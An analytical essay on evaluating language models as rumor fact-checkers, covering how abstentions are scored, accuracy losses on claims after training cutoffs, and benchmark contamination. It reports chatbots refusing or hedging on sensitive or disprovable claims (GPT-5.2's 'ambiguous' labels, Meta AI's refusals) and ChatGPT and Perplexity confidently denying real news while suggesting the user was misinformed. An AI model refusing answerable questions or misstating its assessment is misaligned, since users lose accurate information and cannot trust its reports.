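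None of the 18 models was as accurate at the first point as the program that always answers "ambiguous". Xu and colleagues anticipated this problem and also report macro-F1, on which GPT-5.2 did best and the program does poorly. Their measure of how well a model recognises uncertainty is less convincing. For three days before the event, they subtract a model's accuracy under the final label from its accuracy under the evidence-based label, and call models with a large difference "uncertainty aware". Llama 3.1 8B had one of the largest differences, at 38 points, but the program would have a difference of 51 points without recognising uncertainty at all. Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 of 60% shows that it did more than repeat one answer, though it was right only half the time once the evidence was available.

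The overall ranking has a related flaw, because two of the 12 results it averages for each model are accuracy and macro-F1 three days before the event, scored against the final label. Xu and colleagues say that a high score there often reflects guessing, but they include these results to give a fuller picture of how models behave. Qwen3-235B ranks first with 72.40% and GPT-5.2 fourth with 71.52%. Without those two results, both models average 76.8%, so GPT-5.2 ranks lower only because it was cautious when there was little evidence.

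GPT-5.2 can also be too cautious. On the day of the event, the evidence was enough to reject 1,390 of the claims. GPT-5.2 correctly called 83.24% of these fake. It called three real and 147 ambiguous, and gave no answer for the other 83, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects. Some of the ambiguous labels may be reasonable. One claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 prisoners. The correct label is "fake", but a list of headlines can seldom rule out a private demand.

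A missing answer can also result from a technical fault. Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged 1.76% when its answers were limited to 128 tokens, because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. It averaged 54.60% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Researchers who counted every missing answer as an abstention would have wrongly concluded that the model was being cautious.

LiveFact covers more than politics, and o4-mini generated its fake claims, so the results may not apply to political rumors that people actually spread. The wording might also reveal the label, since o4-mini had separate instructions for each kind of claim. Xu and colleagues check for memorized answers by swapping the names in the claims. Still, LiveFact's way of scoring "unclear" is better than a fixed rule, because it credits that answer only when the evidence is insufficient.

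### Real events that chatbots denied

A model that leans towards disbelief will sometimes deny real news. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, would not discuss the shooting with some users. Meta explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024) that it had programmed the chatbot to reply that it could not provide information about the event, because early reports were confused and the model had no training data on it. In a small number of cases the chatbot answered anyway, and sometimes asserted that the shooting had not happened, which conspiracy theorists were also claiming at the time.

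Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for PolitiFact that the refusals also led some social media users to accuse Meta of hiding information about the shooting. Kaplan denied any bias but acknowledged that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. A test that scored these refusals as good judgement would credit the model with a decision that Meta made.

The denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture are better documented. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported the capture for the Associated Press at 8:35 a.m. Eastern. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, *Wired* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a little before 9 a.m. why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that the events had happened. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT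 can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

Both chatbots denied the claim and speculated about its source. ChatGPT suggested that the confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity's answer, which CJR quotes, said that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true and could have alerted a careful reader that the information was old. CJR worries that confident answers like these may lead people who have read accurate news to believe they were manipulated.

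One question put to four services can't show how often chatbots deny real events. Perplexity's error may also have come from how its system handled this question. The company told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer.

### What a confident error says about lying

ChatGPT's denial would have received the maximum penalty of 4 as an answer in VeriTaS. That penalty fairly reflects how untruthful the denial was, and the speculation about social media makes the denial worse, because ChatGPT had no evidence of where the user had heard the news. Showing that the denial was a lie would also require evidence that the model believed Maduro had been captured.

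The available explanations suggest the opposite. CJR blames an automated decision not to search, and Kaplan describes Meta AI's denials as hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a model produces without any basis. Neither account is conclusive, because Kaplan speaks for Meta and CJR was judging from outside. Asking the same version of ChatGPT neutral questions repeatedly that morning, without search, would have been a better test, as in the method of Ren and colleagues. ChatGPT's correct answer two days later does not count, because by then it had looked up the news.

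An abstention can also be dishonest. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" to 147 claims that the evidence disproved, and they attribute this to excessive caution. They could check by asking GPT-5.2 directly whether the headlines contradict each claim. If it answered yes but still rated the claim "ambiguous", that rating would misrepresent its assessment of the evidence. A rumor test meant to measure honesty would need a similar follow-up question for correct answers too.

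## How far accuracy falls on new claims

Without a search tool, the eight models tested on VeriTaS were right 5 to 19 percentage points less often on claims from early 2026 than on claims from the whole period since 2020. Two earlier studies also found that models did worse on claims from after their training cutoff. Three others found no fall or a rise, and one of those used more than 60,000 claims. The evidence for a fall is stronger, mainly because two of the studies that found one kept the share of false claims the same before and after the cutoff. The size of the fall is much less certain, because none of the six studies separates the effect of a claim's newness from that of its difficulty.

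### Three studies that found a fall

Rothermel and colleagues compared accuracy over time on a smaller version of VeriTaS, with 50 sound and 50 compromised claims from each of the 25 quarters between early 2020 and March 2026. They report that the average squared error rises from roughly 0.6 before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rises from about 0.3 to over 0.7. A program that always answers 0, for "uncertain", scores about 1. The averages of 0.6 and 0.8 may be rough readings of a graph, since the scores listed for the eight models average 0.49 over all 25 quarters and 0.72 on the full set of 1,000 claims for the first quarter of 2026. The error grows by at least 0.2 in both sets of figures.

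The table gives the models' accuracy on the same two sets.

| Model | All 25 quarters | First quarter of 2026 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 45.3% | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.3% | 42.0% | 14.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 44.2% | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 81.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 81.4% | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 82.2% | 77.2% | 5.0 |
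| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 74.4% | 69.8% | 4.6 |

The real falls are probably larger than these, because the 25 quarters include some from after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, so more than a third of the quarters came after it. If the model's accuracy dropped once at the cutoff and then stayed at 45%, the drop was about 30 points. Accuracy may instead have declined gradually as the model's background knowledge went out of date.

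Yang and colleagues tested seven models on RealFactBench claims from before 2024 and from 2025, leaving out 2024 itself. They call the results "accuracy", but the figures are macro-F1 scores. The models could also answer "Unknown". The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Macro-F1: before 2024 / 2025 | "Unknown" answers: before 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.92% / 45.40% | 8.30% / 29.75% |
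| GPT-4o | 70.07% / 48.74% | 7.53% / 29.00% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.62% / 51.62% | 6.87% / 13.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91% / 64.36% | 5.59% / 9.00% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the least accuracy of the seven models. Its training data ran through November 2024, only weeks before the newer claims begin, while GPT-4o's stopped more than a year before them. This fits the idea that recent background knowledge helps, though Claude was also the strongest model on the older claims. The newer group is fairly small. It appears to have about 400 claims, because every model's share of "Unknown" answers in it is a whole multiple of 0.25%.

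The earliest of the three studies tested models that are now outdated, but it has the cleanest design. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) used 300 statements from before September 2021, the training cutoff that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared, and 300 from after it. Each set has 150 true statements from leading newspapers and 150 false ones from AFP's fact-checks, divided evenly among six world regions. Five versions of the two models judged every statement five times as "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. On the older statements, the best version, GPT-4 from March 2023, was right about 82% of the time. All five versions did worse on the newer ones.

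To estimate the size of the fall, Mirza and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − 0.69 · after + terms for the model and the region

Here a is a constant, and "after" is 1 for a statement from after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. Since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for statements from after the cutoff. For the March version of GPT-4, on statements from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, this means a fall in accuracy from about 82% to 69%.

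The reported margin of error is too narrow. The regression treats 15,000 answers as independent, but they are 25 answers to each of 600 statements, and a model usually gives the same answer when asked again. In the worst case, where all 25 answers to a statement agree, the margin should be five times as wide. The coefficient would then lie between about −1.03 and −0.35, and the drop in GPT-4's accuracy would be between 6 and 20 points. Accuracy very probably fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

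### Studies that found no fall

Hoes, Altay and Bermeo tested ChatGPT in 2023 on more than 12,000 statements that PolitiFact had checked. According to a summary by Mirza and colleagues, ChatGPT was about as accurate on statements from the ten months after its training cutoff as on earlier ones.

Quelle and Bovet got a similar result with 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022. Without search, GPT-3.5 averaged 63.5% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 75.2% when the six ratings were grouped into true and false halves. Both models tended to do better on later claims, and neither model's accuracy fell suddenly after September 2021.

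The largest study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, generally found higher accuracy on claims from after a model's training cutoff than on earlier ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66.05% to 79.75%, GPT-4o's from 72.57% to 80.45%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.33% to 68.55%, while that of the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 55%.

Two newer papers also report little change over time, but their results reveal little about stored knowledge. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims and found performance "largely stable over time". Without any documents, however, DeepSeek-V3 rated only 26% of the claims correctly, and guessing among six ratings would get about 17%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the research, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking,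 but Curated Evidence Can Help*, also cautions that most of the claims were older than the test.

In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B judged 196 claims published after its release with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as it judged older ones. But the model was given retrieved evidence for both groups. The result suggests that documents can make up for missing knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would have done without them.

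### The share of false claims

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* compares plain accuracy before and after the cutoff and finds a rise. A larger share of false claims after the cutoff could have produced that rise by itself, because it favors a model that leans towards answering "false". In the study by Quelle and Bovet, GPT-3.5 averaged 84.5% on the false half of the ratings and 42.5% on the true half. A model with the same rates throughout would score 66% on a set in which 56% of the claims were false and 80% on a set in which 89% were. Those figures almost exactly match GPT-3.5's scores before and after the cutoff in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*.

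A share of 89% would be normal for recent fact-checks, since the 2024 claims that Fontana and colleagues collected were even more lopsided. The claims in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* also come from different collections, with most of those up to 2020 taken from an existing dataset called X-Fact and the later ones from Data Commons.

The changing mix of claims may not fully explain the improvement. In a regression in the same paper that controlled for each claim's rating, language and style, GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer rose by 9.8% for each later year. The improvement therefore seems to be partly a long-term trend, which could hide a moderate fall in accuracy at the cutoff.

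The same problem affects Quelle and Bovet's graph. Their sample is balanced by rating overall but may not be balanced in any one year. If the 2022 claims included more Pants on Fire claims, which both models rated most accurately, accuracy would have gone up even if the models had less information about the events.

A change in the mix of true and false claims could have exaggerated the fall on RealFactBench. The benchmark has unequal numbers of each, and macro-F1 can fall when the mix changes, even if a model judges each kind of claim as well as before. GPT-4o scored 58%, 56% and 49% on the benchmark's three kinds of task but 64.5% on all of them together, which would be impossible with plain accuracy because the overall score would be a weighted average of the three.

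Yang and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. GPT-4o's coefficient dropped from 0.405 on the older claims to −0.022 on the newer ones. A change in the mix of true and false claims can shrink the coefficient, but it would stay above zero if the model could still tell them apart. So GPT-4o probably did get worse, though the 21-point fall in macro-F1 may overstate how much.

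Global-Liar and VeriTaS have equal numbers of true and false claims in every period, so a change in the proportion of true claims cannot explain why accuracy fell in them. This is the main reason to trust them over the studies that found accuracy rose.

### How refusals count

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* excludes refusals from its accuracy figures, and this may also have contributed to the rise. A follow-up in the paper's supplement, which added 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, suggests that it did. GPT-4o refused 51.6% of the added claims, compared with 43.0% of the main set, and GPT-3.5 refused 34.7%, compared with 16.6%.

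The researchers also had GPT-4o pick out the claims about specific events from after each model's cutoff. It picked 1,970 for its own cutoff, so about a third of these recent claims did not depend on a new event. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970, and 83.5% of those verdicts were right. The table shows the accuracy when refusals count as wrong.

| Model and claims | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as wrong |
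|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, main set | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-3.5, later events | 74.6% | about 49% |
| GPT-4o, main set | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, later events | 83.5% | 38.9% |

Under another reasonable rule, GPT-3.5's 5-point rise becomes a fall of about 9 points, and GPT-4o's 10-point rise becomes a fall of 3, so the rises are weak evidence that models cope well with new claims. The 49% figure assumes that GPT-3.5 refused claims about later events as often as the other new claims.

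Refusals may also have hidden a fall in accuracy in the study by Quelle and Bovet, whose models could answer "uncertain". The researchers probably left those answers out of their accuracy figures. Each rating had 500 claims, so every figure would be a multiple of 0.2% if all the answers counted, but most are not.

Global-Liar has the opposite problem, because it counts "unclear" as wrong. A model that gives that answer more often can score lower even if it makes no more mistakes on the statements it judges. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 marked 54 of the 300 older statements "unclear", compared with 28 for the March version. The June version therefore scored 75% and the March version 82%, but on the statements they did judge, they were almost equal, at 91% and 90%. Mirza and colleagues report that the models answered "unclear" more often on the newer statements, and that the June version's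 accuracy fell the most. Some of that fall came from additional "unclear" answers rather than wrong judgments.

But caution can't explain all of the falls in accuracy. On RealFactBench, Moonshot-V1's macro-F1 fell by 17 points while its share of "Unknown" answers rose by less than 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on only 19% of the early 2026 claims in VeriTaS, so its high squared error must come mostly from confident mistakes.

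### Blurred cutoffs and small samples

Quelle and Bovet suggest that their models learned about events after September 2021 from later training on human feedback. This is plausible for the first months after the cutoff. Results from Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have known something about seven of the ten months after the cutoff that Hoes, Altay and Bermeo studied. But Mirza and colleagues found that accuracy fell for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same official cutoff, so any added knowledge did not make up for the missing training data in their test.

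Later training probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's 83.5% accuracy on the follow-up claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* used a fixed version of the model from May 2024, and the follow-up claims begin in August 2024. If the follow-up used the same version, the model cannot have learned the verdicts on those claims, so its accuracy must come from older knowledge, from guessing "false", or from refusing the harder claims.

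An effective cutoff well before the stated one can also hide a drop in accuracy. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Llama 3.1 70B has the same stated cutoff. If its political knowledge declines in a similar way, many claims from before that cutoff were already unfamiliar to it, and we would expect a flat score of about 55% on both sides.

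Small samples are a problem too. The claims Quelle and Bovet used stop in 2022, so at most 15 months of them come after the cutoff. That is only about 230 of the 3,000 claims if they are spread evenly across months. The main line in their graph is a yearly average, so a sudden drop would take a full year to show fully. They also plot a three-month average, but it would cover only about 50 claims at a time, so chance could move it by more than 10 points.

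The graph in VeriTaS has a milder version of this weakness. It averages across 200 claims at a time, or about half a year, and only about 230 claims come after GPT-5.2's stated cutoff of August 2025. The graph is good evidence that errors grow after the cutoff, but not of how quickly they grow.

### Separating newness from difficulty

Even with a balanced test set and a sensible rule for refusals, accuracy might fall because the newer claims are harder. Difficulty varies widely by topic. Hoes, Altay and Bermeo found that ChatGPT was right on 82.1% of claims about COVID-19 but only 63.8% of claims about government. If a fifth of the claims in a test shifted from COVID-19 to government, accuracy would drop by almost 4 points regardless of the model's training data. Guo and colleagues found that models also have more background on some post-cutoff events than on others, and He and colleagues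 showed that older facts settle some new claims.

Fact-checked material has also changed over the years VeriTaS covers. The share of AI-generated images and videos in its claims passed 25% by the end of 2025. The share of claims with videos rose too, and these were the hardest for almost every model. But Rothermel and colleagues found that errors grew after the cutoff even on claims without images or videos, so it is unlikely that the change in media caused the whole effect. The text claims could still have become harder for other reasons.

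Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same claims is a better way to check whether errors rise because claims are newer or because they are harder. Rothermel and colleagues report that every model's error rose after its own cutoff. The cutoffs range from October 2023 for GPT-4o to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. If harder claims were the only cause, the errors of all eight models should have risen at the same time. The researchers do not estimate how much of the rise comes from newness, but a simple subtraction could provide an estimate.

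Suppose model A's cutoff falls between an older and a newer period, while model B's training data covers both. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Older claims | Newer claims | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff between the two periods | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Model B, trained past both periods | 78% | 70% | 8 |

The newer claims are not new to model B, so its 8-point fall suggests that they are harder. If they are equally hard for model A, then 8 of its 15 points come from difficulty, and the other 7 are the estimated effect of newness:

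(75 − 60) − (78 − 70) = 7

The estimate depends on the choice of model B. A stronger model may do better on hard claims, so its accuracy would fall too little and some of the remaining 7 points would still come from difficulty. If the newer period is close to model B's cutoff, its training data may contain little about those months. Part of its fall in accuracy would then come from newness, and 7 points would underestimate that effect. The best choice is a model of similar ability whose cutoff is at least several months after the newer period. FinCutBench, the finance test, instead controlled for difficulty with a model whose training data ended before any of the months in the test.

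Sampling error is a bigger obstacle than it may seem. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on two sets of n claims each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 300 claims per period, as in Global-Liar, and accuracies of 75% and 60%, the margin of error on the fall in accuracy is about 7 points either way. Model A's fall of 15 points could be anything from about 8 to 22. Subtracting model B's fall leaves 7 points, but this figure is less certain because model B's fall has its own margin of about 7 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the combined margin would be about 10 points, so the effect of newness could be zero. In practice the margin would be somewhat narrower, since both models judge the same claims and tend to fail on the same ones. Researchers would need about 2,500 claims per period to reduce the combined margin to 3.5 points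 without relying on this overlap.

The full version of VeriTaS has 1,000 claims per quarter, enough to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on 4,000 claims from 2022, which both models' training data should cover, and 4,000 from 2024, which are new only to GPT-4o. The margin of error would be below 3 points. Researchers would have to use squared error alongside accuracy because GPT-5.2 gives many uncertain answers.

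### Old claims are not the same as famous ones

These studies compare old claims with new ones, and most of the old claims were never famous. Global-Liar, for example, includes the false claim that the French footballer Paul Pogba quit the national team in protest at remarks by President Macron. VeriTaS draws on everything that more than 100 fact-checking organisations publish, most of which gets little attention. The measured drops in accuracy therefore don't show how much worse a model does on this week's rumor than on a famous debunked claim, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election.

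That gap is probably larger than the falls in accuracy in these studies, because training data repeats a famous claim and its refutation many times. It could be small for new rumors that closely follow an old template. Researchers could measure it by testing a model on famous old claims, little-known old claims and new rumors, matched by topic and rating. They could estimate fame from the number of pages in Common Crawl that discuss a claim, or from the number of fact-checkers who covered it. The gap between famous and little-known old claims would show how much repetition in the training data helps, and the gap between little-known old claims and new rumors would show the effect of the date. Researchers would still need a model B whose training data extends past all the claims, since a famous hoax may also be easier to recognize as false.

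## How later model versions use up a test set

A rumor that spread on social media in September 2024 became a famous debunked claim within four months. It said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and Donald Trump repeated it on September 10 in a televised debate with Kamala Harris. City officials said they had no credible reports of this, fact-checkers around the world rated the claim false, and PolitiFact named it the Lie of the Year in December.

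Whether the rumor still works as a test item depends on the model. The table shows what four models' training data probably contains, based on their stated cutoffs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Probable coverage of the rumor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | the debate and the first fact-checks, thinly |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | almost a year of fact-checks and commentary |
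| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | more than a year and a half of both |

A test item therefore expires separately for each model. The Springfield claim is newer than GPT-4o mini's training data, so it can be used to test that model for as long as anyone can run it.

If GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 both label the claim false, each gets one point. GPT-4o mini's training data cannot include a fact-check of the claim. Its answer may come from the claim's resemblance to much older stories about immigrants eating pets, or just from a tendency to answer "false". GPT-5.2 may be repeating a verdict that appeared many times in its training data.

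The same ambiguity affects the score on a whole test set. Suppose a model learned the answers to a share k of the claims in training. If it is right on a share r of those and a share u of the rest, then

score = k · r + (1 − k) · u

If an older version knows none of the claims and scores 75%, its accuracy on unfamiliar claims (u) is 75%. A newer version that knows half of the claims and gets 95% of that half right would also score 75% if its u were only 55%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions. The older version would be much better at judging unfamiliar rumors, even though the scores are the same.

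### How the answers reach a newer version

A later cutoff adds ordinary news coverage of the rumors to the training data. A model can learn from reports on Springfield that officials denied the story, even if it never sees a fact-check. Fact-check articles also give the verdict, usually in wording close to that of researchers' tests.

A published test set can leak even more, because it pairs the exact text of each item with its label. This matters most for sentences that exist nowhere else, such as the corrected claims that language models wrote, which make up almost half of VeriTaS, and the fake claims that o4-mini invented for LiveFact. A newer model may know the events behind such a claim and still have to work out the answer, unless its developer trained it on the test file. When Xu and colleagues simulated that case by training Qwen3-30B on LiveFact's claims and answers, the model's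 accuracy on them rose from 77.00% to 99.89%.

Developers can also change a product's training cutoff without changing its name. The ChatGPT that PolitiFact tested in 2023 had a cutoff of September 2021, while the one that denied Maduro's capture in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024. A score reported only for "ChatGPT" could belong to either. Even two versions with the same cutoff can perform differently, as the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 did on Global-Liar.

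A developer can also add recent facts without any training by putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot usually receives before the user's first message. Willison quotes the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which describes a dispute over export controls and a suspension that happened after the model's training data ended. It includes the statement that "Claude knows about them only from this notice" and an instruction not to deny the suspension. A rumor test that asked about the suspension in the chat app would measure whether the model had read the notice. Researchers who call a model directly usually write their own system prompt, so this problem mainly affects tests of finished products.

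### What the models of late 2026 have outgrown

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 and the three smaller models in its current lineup. OpenAI lists April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and the cutoff for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is unlikely to be earlier. The table compares these dates, and those of two older Claude models, with the dates of the newest claims in three published test sets.

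| Claims | Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (January 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimReview2025Q4, October to December 2025 | new | outgrown | outgrown | outgrown |
| LiveFact, November and December 2025 | new | outgrown | outgrown | outgrown |
| VeriTaS, January to March 2026 | new | new from February | outgrown | outgrown |

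The newest models also have stated cutoffs later than the claims in the older sets, including Global-Liar, RealFactBench and the 2024 claims that Fontana and colleagues collected. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably covers March 2026 thinly, so many VeriTaS claims from that month may still be new to it, but researchers can no longer assume that they are.

Google's Gemini 4 needs a separate check because the gap between a model's training cutoff and its release varies by developer. He et al. tested Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the same claims, and list their cutoffs as January 2025 and August 2025. A test set with no claims newer than Claude Fable 5.2's cutoff could therefore still have some that are newer than Gemini 4's.

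A test set can quickly stop being newer than a model's training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a release date of June 9, 2026 and a cutoff of January. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 with a cutoff of June, so the cutoff moved five months in twelve weeks. Two of the three months in VeriTaS's newest quarter were later than the January cutoff, but none were later than the June cutoff.

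Not every new version causes this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same stated cutoff, so a rumor from August 2026 should be equally new to both. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also share a cutoff of January 2026. Comparing models with the same cutoff is fairer than comparing models with different ones.

### Refreshing the claims

The obvious remedy is to keep adding new claims. Rothermel and colleagues do this every quarter and say that generally only the most recent quarter is suitable for reliable benchmarking. But a quarterly schedule can be too slow. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, the latest complete quarter was April to June, which fell entirely within the model's stated training period. Researchers had to wait until the end of September for a full quarter of new claims, and then for the fact-checks and processing.

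Xu and colleagues refresh LiveFact monthly, so by that date it would have provided claims from July and August. Generating the November 2025 claims with o4-mini cost about $56, and GPT-4o mini could produce claims of similar quality for $2.34. The researchers' own review of the claims is the expensive part, and they acknowledge that it limits how many they can release each month. They plan to have language models do part of the reviewing.

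Monthly sets of real rumors would also be small. VeriTaS has about 390 English claims per quarter, or 130 per month. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points on a quarterly set and 7 on a monthly one. The margin would be wider for a set limited to American politics.

Updates to a test set can also stop. Xiao et al. announced in 2025 that they would "continuously update" XFACTA, a set of about 2,400 claims from social media. The last update, according to He et al., was in August 2025, the month the XFACTA paper appeared. In 2026, Rothermel et al. found that the set had not changed for more than eight months. The updates may have stopped because XFACTA relied on human annotation. Its claims can still test old models, but the training data of every leading model of late 2026 probably extends past them.

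The supply of fact-checks that automated updates depend on is shrinking. The number of ClaimReview records rose until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since, according to Rothermel and colleagues, who list the end of ClaimReview as a risk to their own updates. VeriTaS can tolerate some decline, because it needs only 1,000 claims and fact-checkers have published nearly 10,000 records per quarter on average since 2016. Researchers who want new rumors about one country's elections can tolerate only a much smaller one.

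### Comparing one round with the next

Refreshing the test set makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If last year's model scored 70% on last year's claims and this year's model scores 75% on this year's, the newer model may be better or the newer claims may be easier. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by running one or more unchanged *reference models* in both rounds.

LiveFact provides a real example. Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download and keep unchanged, averaged 72.40% on the November 2025 claims and 71.02% on the December ones. The model was the same, so the drop of 1.4 points must come from the claims or from chance. If a new model took only the December test and scored 73.0%, its estimated score on the November claims would be

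73.0 + (72.40 − 71.02) = 74.4

Averaging several reference models would give a better estimate, since any one model may score unusually low on a particular month. Xu and colleagues ran eight downloadable models in December but left out the commercial ones, although a full run of GPT-5.2 had cost only $9.27 in November.

In a closed-book test, the reference models go out of date. GPT-4o, which Rothermel and colleagues include as an older model for comparison, has a cutoff of October 2023. By 2028, its training data will not cover who held most offices in the previous four years. Its score may drop for that reason alone, and correcting a new model's score by adding that drop would make the new model look better than it is. Researchers can reduce this error by replacing reference models one at a time, after running each replacement alongside the current ones for a few rounds.

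Changes in how a test set is made can also affect the comparison. The switch to newer Gemini models for VeriTaS's early 2026 claims probably had little effect on the labels, but the new wording might make the claims easier or harder.

### Fixed versions, private items and delayed release

Reference models have to stay available. Developers sell access to *snapshots*, versions of a model that should not change, but eventually retire them. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 until at least September 1, 2027, a year after its release, which guarantees only about four quarterly rounds. A downloaded model has no retirement date, though it may be weaker than the commercial models people use.

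A model's name doesn't always show which snapshot a researcher tested. The list of models behind VeriTaS gives a date for its version of GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025) but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra also lists a snapshot name with no date. A missing date doesn't mean that the developer changed the model, but researchers should record the day of each test as well as the name. Even when the snapshot is fixed, the result may not apply to the chat product, where the model and the system prompt can both change.

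Researchers can also keep the test items private. Rothermel and colleagues give access to VeriTaS only to eligible researchers who request it, partly to stop automated programs from copying the data. This makes the labelled file less likely to enter training data. A fully private set would be safer, but outsiders could not check its labels. Its claims would also still reach the developers of commercial models, because researchers have to submit every claim to test those models.

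Keeping test items private protects a test of rumors less well than a test of newly written mathematics problems. A new mathematics problem may exist only in the test, but the Springfield rumor was widely reported, so hiding the test item would not have kept the story or its fact-checks out of GPT-5.2's training data.

For most rumor tests, it makes more sense to keep the set private until the current models have been tested and then publish it. Others can then check the labels and repeat the test on the same snapshots, but they cannot use the claims while they are newest. Publication makes the claims less useful for testing future models, but those models' later training cutoffs will soon do that anyway.

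### The name-swap check

Xu and colleagues also try to measure whether a model has memorized a test set. They replace the important names in each claim with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and make the same changes in the background description and search results. A model should give the same answer to both versions if it judges the claim from the evidence, but it may not if it has memorized answers about Trump.

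They combine two measurements into a score called the SSA factor, after the Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier, their name for the method:

SSA factor = (score on original claims − score on swapped claims) × share of answers that changed × 100

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original claims and 70 of the swapped ones right, and 20 of its answers change. Its factor is 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2. If another model's score drops from 75 to 74 and four of its answers change, its factor is 0.01 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.04.

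To test the method, Xu and colleagues deliberately trained three models on LiveFact. The claims and their answers made up 30% of the training examples, and each model went through them three times. The table gives the results before and after this training.

| Model | Score gap: before / after | Answers changed: before / after | SSA factor: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 4.90 / 15.24 points | 1.53% / 33.99% | 0.08 / 5.18 |
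| Qwen3-4B | 6.56 / 14.58 points | 2.76% / 45.72% | 0.18 / 6.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 / 13.53 points | 5.31% / 39.16% | 0.08 / 5.30 |

The factor clearly separates the trained models from the untrained ones, but two of the "before" figures look wrong. Qwen3-30B's accuracy moved by 5 to 17 points when the names changed. Since accuracy cannot change by more than the share of answers that changed, at least 8% of its answers must have changed on average, which would make its factor about 0.4 or more. The gap for Qwen3-4B seems to come from the scores of a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The scores that Xu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B elsewhere give a gap of 0.9 points.

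Swapping names also removes only part of the benefit of memorization. With evidence from up to three days after the event, training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 23 points on the original claims, but also by 13 points on the swapped ones. The model may have recognized the stories under their new names. For example, a model that had read about Springfield would probably recognize a story about immigrants eating pets in any town. Or it may have learned what LiveFact's fake claims sound like. The score on swapped claims therefore doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without leakage.

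The simulation is also an extreme case. A model trained three times on every test question and its answer is much easier to detect than one whose training data included a few fact-checks among billions of other pages. Xu and colleagues have not yet shown that their check detects this second kind of leakage, but they expect the check to become more useful as LiveFact's older rounds age.

Multiplying the two measurements can hide a problem. If 30 answers change but the gains and losses cancel out, the score gap is zero, so the product is zero too. It is better to report both measurements as well as their product.

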